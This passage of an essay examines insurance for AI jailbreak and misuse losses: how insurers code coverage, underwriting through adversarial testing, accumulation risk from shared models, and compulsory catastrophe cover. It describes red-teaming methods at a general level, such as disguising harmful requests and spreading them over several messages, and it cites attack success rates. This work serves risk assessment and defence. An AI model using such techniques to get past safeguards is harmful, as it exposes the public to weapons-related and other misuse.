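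The study by Leung and colleagues seems at first to contradict the 90% estimate. It compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, making 1,430 combinations. Three people coded each combination separately and then discussed their disagreements. They coded 243 combinations as affirmative cover, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded, and found no public position for the other 969. Affirmative cover made up 52.7% of the 461 combinations with a public position.

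The two figures can both be right because Leung and colleagues count combinations, not money. A new AI policy with a handful of customers counts as much as standard cyber insurance. The coders also relied largely on public descriptions, and treated a threat as covered if the insurer mentioned it in its marketing. Leung and colleagues call the result an upper bound on the cover that insurers visibly offer.

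Their results for jailbreaks are more useful than the totals. They coded six products, from Armilla, Munich Re, AIUC, Testudo, Coalition and Vouch, as covering a "jailbreak / safety bypass", and standard cyber and technology errors-and-omissions (tech E&O) insurance as silent. Two sets of exclusions, Berkley's and those for architects and other design professionals, removed cover. The remaining 16 products had no public position.

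Coalition's endorsement is much narrower than its marketing suggests. It still requires a failure of computer security, so a policyholder could easily lose a dispute over a jailbreak that produced only harmful text. A buyer who relied on the coding alone would expect to be covered.

In a companion paper, most of the same researchers compared the threats with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data changes, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may be offering the cover they find easiest to define and price. Drift can go unreported, so the absence of public incidents doesn't prove the cover is useless.

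### Policies that name AI losses

Four products show how differently insurers define an AI loss. The table draws on descriptions by Hinton and by Leung and colleagues.

| Product | What the insurer covers | Limit | Harmful content or jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Failure to meet a performance guarantee that the policyholder gave its customers | Set for each guarantee | Hinton lists harmful content among the covered risks, and Leung and colleagues code jailbreaks as covered |
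| Armilla AI Liability | Liability for AI model errors and agent failures | Up to $25 million | Leung and colleagues code jailbreaks as covered |
| AIUC AI Liability | Agent failures, including invented facts, infringement and data leaks | Up to $50 million | Leung and colleagues code jailbreaks as covered |
| AXA XL endorsement | Poisoned training data, infringement of rights in training data, and breaches of the EU AI Act | Part of the policy it amends | No public position on jailbreaks |

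Munich Re's approach could suit a company whose customers want firm promises. Suppose the integrator guarantees that its assistant will refuse at least 98% of 1,000 agreed test requests. Coalition's tech E&O terms would probably exclude that guarantee. If Munich Re agreed to back it, the insurer would pay when the assistant refused fewer than 980 requests. This would protect customers against a general decline in the assistant's refusals. But the policy would pay nothing if the assistant refused 985, even if one of the 15 answers it gave contained a weapon recipe.

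Armilla's and AIUC's liability policies look closer to what the integrator needs, because a claim can arise from a single failure. The integrator would still need the insurer to confirm in writing that answering a prohibited question counts as an "error" even when the answer is right, and to say whether the policy excludes bodily injury. Otherwise, the integrator could buy $50 million of cover that names jailbreaks and still have nothing for the victims of an attack.

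AIUC links its insurance to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it developed. The standard applies to companies that deploy AI agents and has no controls for the developers that supply their models. It could therefore help an underwriter assess the integrator, but it would be a poor test of Moonshot.

These products are also new. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, but Leung and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Armilla and AIUC had offered affirmative liability cover for less than two policy years. None of the affirmative products had a published record of how its losses developed. Buyers don't yet know how these insurers will handle a large, disputed claim.

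### How an underwriter could assess a safeguard

Underwriters have so few claims to study that they have to learn about a safeguard mainly by testing it. Trout and colleagues propose substituting test results for some of the missing loss data. They distinguish between asking whether a car has brakes and measuring its stopping distance. For an AI product, the equivalent of stopping distance is how many attacks get past its safeguards.

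When the technology company Cisco tested 15 models, attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Trout and colleagues describe similar variation in a study where researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of comparable age and ability. The results depended heavily on the developers' safeguards.

An insurer that ignored such differences could lose its best customers. Suppose two products each face 20 serious jailbreak attempts a year. Attacks succeed 8% of the time against the first product and 88% against the second, and each success has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected annual losses are

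20 × 0.08 × 0.01 × $1 million = $16,000

20 × 0.88 × 0.01 × $1 million = $176,000.

If the insurer charges both companies the average, $96,000, the first has good reason to go elsewhere. If it leaves, the insurer keeps only the second and expects to lose $80,000 a year on it. This is adverse selection, in which a single price attracts the customers most likely to claim.

Direct requests would probably not reveal the difference, because both models might refuse 99% of them. Developers train models to refuse obvious requests, so testing with those mostly confirms that the training took place. The underwriter needs to know what happens when a skilled person disguises the request, spreads it over several messages, or changes approach after each failure.

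Adversarial tests should use the whole product, including any filters the integrator has added, because that is what the insurer will cover. The tester should report the share of attacks that succeeded and how long an expert took to find the first successful one. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the underwriter can be 95% confident that the true success rate for that kind of attack is below about 1%. The result offers little assurance about methods nobody tried. Some tests should stay secret, or developers will train their models to pass them.

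**Monitoring** is harder to verify than to describe on an application. A tester could send disguised attacks through ordinary customer accounts without warning the staff who watch for misuse. The underwriter would then learn how many attacks the staff noticed and how quickly they suspended the accounts. Good logs would also help the insurer and the AI company establish the cause of a later loss. Monitoring doesn't cover copies of Kimi running on other people's computers, so an underwriter assessing Moonshot would have to give more weight to the company's testing before release.

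A company's response time affects how much harm follows the discovery of a jailbreak. If people misuse a known jailbreak twice a day on a hosted service, a company that fixes it in 14 days allows 28 misuses, and one that takes 47 days allows 94. An underwriter could ask for the dates of past safety reports and the company's replies, or send a harmless test report to the company's published address and see who answers.

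**Retesting after updates** matters because a model may be changed or replaced during the policy, which usually lasts a year. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. An integrator that runs downloaded weights can choose when to replace them and test the new version first, but the supplier of a hosted model may change it overnight.

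The underwriter should also consider what the product can do. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes agentic systems as a continuum of autonomy and delegated authority. A jailbroken laboratory assistant that only answers questions is less dangerous than one that can also order biological materials, so two products with the same jailbreak rate may warrant very different premiums.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have better incentives to do this work than independent assurance firms, because insurers pay when their assessment is wrong. But many companies that sell AI policies, including Armilla and AIUC, are managing general agents, which write policies on behalf of other insurers. An agent that earns commission on each sale and bears little of the loss has much the same incentive as an assurance firm to approve a risky customer. The argument is stronger if the agent's pay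 depends on how its policies perform.

Customers can also give AI vendors a reason to adopt safeguards. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* notes that smaller vendors buy insurance to win contracts and have to adopt safeguards to get it. It adds that insurers still lack sophisticated models of the risks from the most advanced AI systems.

Insurers have helped improve safety before. Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s led insurers and American anaesthetists to pool confidential claims to find out what was killing patients. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances probably contributed. AI insurers have hardly any jailbreak claims to learn from, whereas anaesthetists had many claims to study.

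### When one jailbreak leads to many claims

Testing each product separately doesn't tell an insurer how many could fail together. Suppose it sells 200 policies with $5 million limits, and each has a 1% chance per year of a full loss. The expected loss is

200 × 0.01 × $5 million = $10 million.

This is the same whether the losses are independent or all arise from one shared weakness. The standard deviation, which measures how widely annual losses vary, is very different:

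independent losses: $5 million × √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $7 million

one shared loss: $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $99 million.

In the second case the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of 100, on average, and nothing in the other 99. The first 20 or 30 years could easily pass without a claim and look like proof of excellent underwriting.

The difference greatly affects how much capital the insurer needs. European rules require insurers to hold enough to survive a loss expected once in 200 years. That loss is six claims, or $30 million, if the policies are independent, but the full $1 billion if there is a shared weakness. If investors want an 8% return on the capital needed above the expected loss, the annual premium per policy, before other expenses, would be about $58,000 in the first case and $446,000 in the second.

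Real portfolios lie between these extremes, but even partly shared risk can be costly. If half of each policy's 1% risk comes from a common cause, the standard deviation of total losses is still about $71 million.

Hinton describes several ways RAND thinks AI losses could accumulate: attackers could use one method against many systems, many products could depend on one model, AI could make ordinary cyberattacks more effective, and a court or regulator could decide that a widespread practice is unlawful, exposing many companies at once. The Kimi jailbreak raises at least three of these concerns, because many products could contain the same weakness, and one ruling that a jailbroken answer is a product defect would affect all their sellers.

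Open weights reduce the accumulation of losses from an outage, because an integrator running its own copy of Kimi can carry on if Moonshot's servers fail. They don't reduce accumulation from a published jailbreak, since every integrator using that version may have the same weakness. However, a jailbreak's effects are less uniform than an outage's, because somebody still has to use it against each product and some integrators will have filters that stop it. An insurer that assumed every Kimi-based policy would suffer a full loss together would therefore charge too much.

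An insurer could limit how many of its policies depend on one model. If it sold $5 million policies to twenty customers that use Kimi, it would pay at most $100 million even if all twenty made full claims. To enforce such a limit, the insurer has to ask which model each customer uses, and ask again when the customer changes it.

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend the harsher measure of excluding losses from failures by the companies that supply AI models. The insurers' concern is understandable because three suppliers account for over 80% of business deployments. But an integrator using Kimi would lose cover for a weakness it cannot repair at the source. A lower coverage limit for losses from a shared model would leave the integrator with some protection while still controlling the insurer's total loss.

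### Insuring a mass-casualty attack

Insurers commonly judge whether a risk is insurable using criteria that the economist Baruch Berliner set out in 1982, which Leung and colleagues condense into six. The table applies these six to a biological attack aided by a jailbroken model, first for an ordinary policy and then for enough cover to compensate victims of a very large attack.

| Criterion | A $10 million policy for one developer | $50 billion of cover |
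|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance from the policyholder's point of view | Met | Met |
| The insurer can estimate its probability and size | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Losses are largely independent | Doubtful, because one attack may lead to claims against several policyholders | Not met |
| The maximum loss has a bound | Met by the policy limit | Met on paper, but too large for most private insurers |
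| Buyers and insurers can agree on a premium | Possibly | Very unlikely |
| The policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose or become careless | Mostly met if the insurer checks its safeguards | The same |

Insurers routinely cover theft and arson by strangers, so an attacker's intent doesn't make an attack uninsurable, but it does make the probability hard to estimate. Insurers can't tell from the few deaths caused by non-state groups' biological attacks since 1990 whether the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, especially when newer AI models may change the odds. For an attack causing $50 billion in losses, the expected annual loss would be $5 million at the higher probability and $50,000 at the lower.

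Even at the higher estimate, the expected loss is small compared with the cost of holding enough money to pay a claim. An insurer that set aside $50 billion would need $4 billion a year to give investors an 8% return, 800 times the expected loss. It could reduce this cost by sharing the risk with other insurers, but a pandemic would hurt many of them at the same time through their life, health and workers' compensation policies.

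Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, bear catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but would offer almost no cover above $50 billion. For comparison, they estimate American losses, in 2026 dollars, at about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and $20 trillion from COVID-19.

The insurer that sells the $10 million policy has a much easier task, because it can never pay more than the limit. It could still make an attack less likely by testing the developer's safeguards. But if an attack caused $10 billion of harm, the policy would cover only 0.1% of it.

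### Withdrawal or a growing market?

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. It argues that insurers are now regulating AI by withdrawing from it, and that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited.

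The approval figure counts requests to use exclusions, not policies that contain them. An insurer with permission to use an exclusion may add it only to risky accounts, so the figure doesn't show how much cover companies have lost. Estimating that would require knowing how many policies contain these exclusions.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, which is known as silent cover. They also expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which started small and became a $16.6 billion market in the United States.

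Their prediction seems right for losses like the suspended laboratory's. Several insurers already sell relevant cover, and Trout and colleagues cite a Geneva Association survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to generative AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. A 10% increase might pay for better testing, but it would not cover the accumulation in the earlier example, where a shared weakness made the premium more than seven times as high.

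The comparison with cyber insurance is less reassuring for catastrophes. The cyber market grew partly because insurers limited cover for their largest potential losses, including those from state-backed attacks. AI insurance could become just as successful while excluding biological weapons, bodily injury and failures of widely used models. Abraham and Sharkey also rely on silent cover, which shrinks whenever an insurer adds an AI exclusion.

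Some of the disagreement will therefore depend on how carefully insurers draft those exclusions. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach. The warning is reasonable, even though brokers earn money by arranging cover, because an insurer worried about mass casualties doesn't need to exclude a customer's claim for a week of lost work.

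### Trout's compulsory insurance proposal

Cristian Trout, who was lead author on the AIUC report, has proposed requiring developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes. The requirement would not apply to routine losses, and it would encourage developers to form a specialist insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. It would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover only its own risks, because a developer insured this way transfers little of its risk to anyone else. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) discloses a fellowship at AIUC but states that the research predates it and received no AIUC funding.

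The best argument for requiring AI developers to buy insurance is that they can't lose more than they have. A company with $3 billion of assets that causes $50 billion of harm leaves others to bear $47 billion. It may therefore spend too little on safety and see no reason to buy enough insurance. Mandatory insurance would make the company pay for some of that risk in advance, and an insurer with money at stake would want to know how the company tests its models and who reads its safety reports.

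A mutual gives competitors a reason to care about one another's safety. If ten developers each promised to pay $500 million after a catastrophe, the mutual would have $5 billion for claims, half of the $10 billion in the earlier example. Each member would have good reason to object if another left a warning about bioweapons unanswered for 47 days.

Trout and colleagues cite the American nuclear industry as a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators formed a body that inspects members' plants, and the industry's mutual insurer rewards good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents then declined sharply.

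However, the nuclear mutual was developed to cover operators' own losses. A reactor accident can destroy the operator's plant, so the operator wants protection even if nobody sues. A biological attack would leave Moonshot's computers intact, so the company's losses would come mainly from lawsuits. It might win those because the attacker committed a crime or could have found the information elsewhere. If courts seldom held developers liable, a liability mutual would seldom pay, and its members would have little financial reason to inspect one another. Compulsory insurance would therefore work much better alongside clearer liability rules.

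The members would also be less independent than reactor operators, because one jailbreak method might work on several of their models. A developer can't inspect a competitor's safeguards without learning some of its secrets, but an independent inspectorate could protect those secrets by reporting only a score to the members. Competition law might require something similar.

Public money would still have to cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues suggest placing private insurance, a mutual and catastrophe bonds beneath a government backstop. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Leung and colleagues rank a government backstop last among six arrangements that might develop for failures of shared models, because it faces the greatest political obstacles. They expect catastrophe bonds to be difficult too, because nobody has agreed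 on a measurable event that would trigger a payout. An outage is easy to observe, but proving that a jailbroken model contributed to an attack could take years.

An insurance requirement would be hardest to enforce against developers like Moonshot. American law could require developers that sell access in the United States to carry insurance, but Moonshot could stop selling there and continue to publish its weights elsewhere. Lawmakers could instead place the requirement on companies that host Kimi or build products with it. Those companies are easier to regulate, but few could afford catastrophe cover.
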